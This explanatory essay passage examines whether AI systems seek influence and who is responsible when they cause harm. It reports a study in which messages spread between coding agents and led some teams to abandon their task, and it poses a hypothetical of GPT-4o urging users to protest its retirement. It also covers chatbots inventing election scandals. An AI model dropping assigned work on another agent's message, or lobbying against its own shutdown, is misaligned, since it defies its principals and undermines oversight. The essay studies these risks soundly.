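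Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues produced this kind of selection in a laboratory (*Mind Viruses*, 2026). They used an automated search to find messages that spread well among AI agents, then gave the messages to one member of a six-agent coding team. Some teams abandoned their work to promote whale conservation. No person passed the idea from agent to agent, but the researchers had chosen it and designed the search. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning made agents almost immune. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

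### Two opposite errors

A large effect does not show that an AI system sought influence. In August 2025 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, then brought it back within days after users campaigned for its return. The model had a large effect on OpenAI's decision, but users' attachment to it is enough to explain that. Viewers have saved television series, which have no aims, in much the same way. It would have been evidence of an aim if, without being prompted, GPT-4o had urged users to protest once it had information about its retirement, and had tried new appeals when the first ones failed.

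A system without aims can also do harm. Michigan's MiDAS system followed fixed rules and still made about 34,000 false findings of fraud. Before Scotland's election in May 2026, the British think tank Demos found that more than a third of chatbots' answers about the vote were inaccurate, according to The New York Times. Some chatbots invented candidates or financial scandals, and a false accusation can lose a candidate votes even if it was unintended.

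Farrell and colleagues avoid this second mistake, arguing that models' potential impact looks larger when they are seen as cultural technologies, because print and markets transformed whole societies. Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on AI systems seeking power either. A model that doesn't seek power can also help a person who does. For this reason, *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much models help users who are trying to shift power, and whether that help depends on who is asking, rather than whether models seek power themselves.

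### Who is responsible

We can usually assign responsibility for harm without deciding whether an AI system has aims, by asking who could have foreseen and prevented it. Developers choose how to train a model and can test it before release. Deployers, who put the model into a product, choose its instructions, its sources and what it can do without approval. Users decide what to ask for and whether to act on the answer. A company can be both developer and deployer, as xAI was with Grok.

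| Case | Where the direction came from | Who could have prevented or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's remarks about South Africa | Whoever changed the prompt | xAI, by controlling changes to the prompt |
| Answers that favour a candidate | Material the campaign published | The campaign, and the deployer through its choice of sources |
| An influence campaign run by a model | The user who requested it | The user, and the developer and deployer through safeguards and monitoring |
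| A Moltbook agent's manifesto | Its owner, the site's suggestions or the model's training | The owner and the site |
| A persona that reinforces a false belief | Training, shared prompts and the user's own interests | Mainly the developer, since the user may not notice the problem |

Campaigns that publish material for chatbots to find don't fit neatly into this scheme, because they don't build or deploy the chatbot and may never use it. Rules that cover only AI companies and their users would therefore miss them.

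Even if a model sought influence that nobody had assigned, its developer would still have trained and released it, and calling AI an actor could obscure this. Courts can hold a company responsible because it has money to pay damages and managers who can change what it does, but a chatbot has neither. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues don't propose making AI systems legal persons, but they point out that companies can deploy AI widely without a clear account of who is responsible when it effectively makes the decisions.

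Better records would help fill that gap. After the South Africa episode, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, which would let outsiders check what the company had told the chatbot to say. But a prompt won't show a slant that comes from training or from the websites a chatbot reads, so auditors would still need to test the chatbot's answers.
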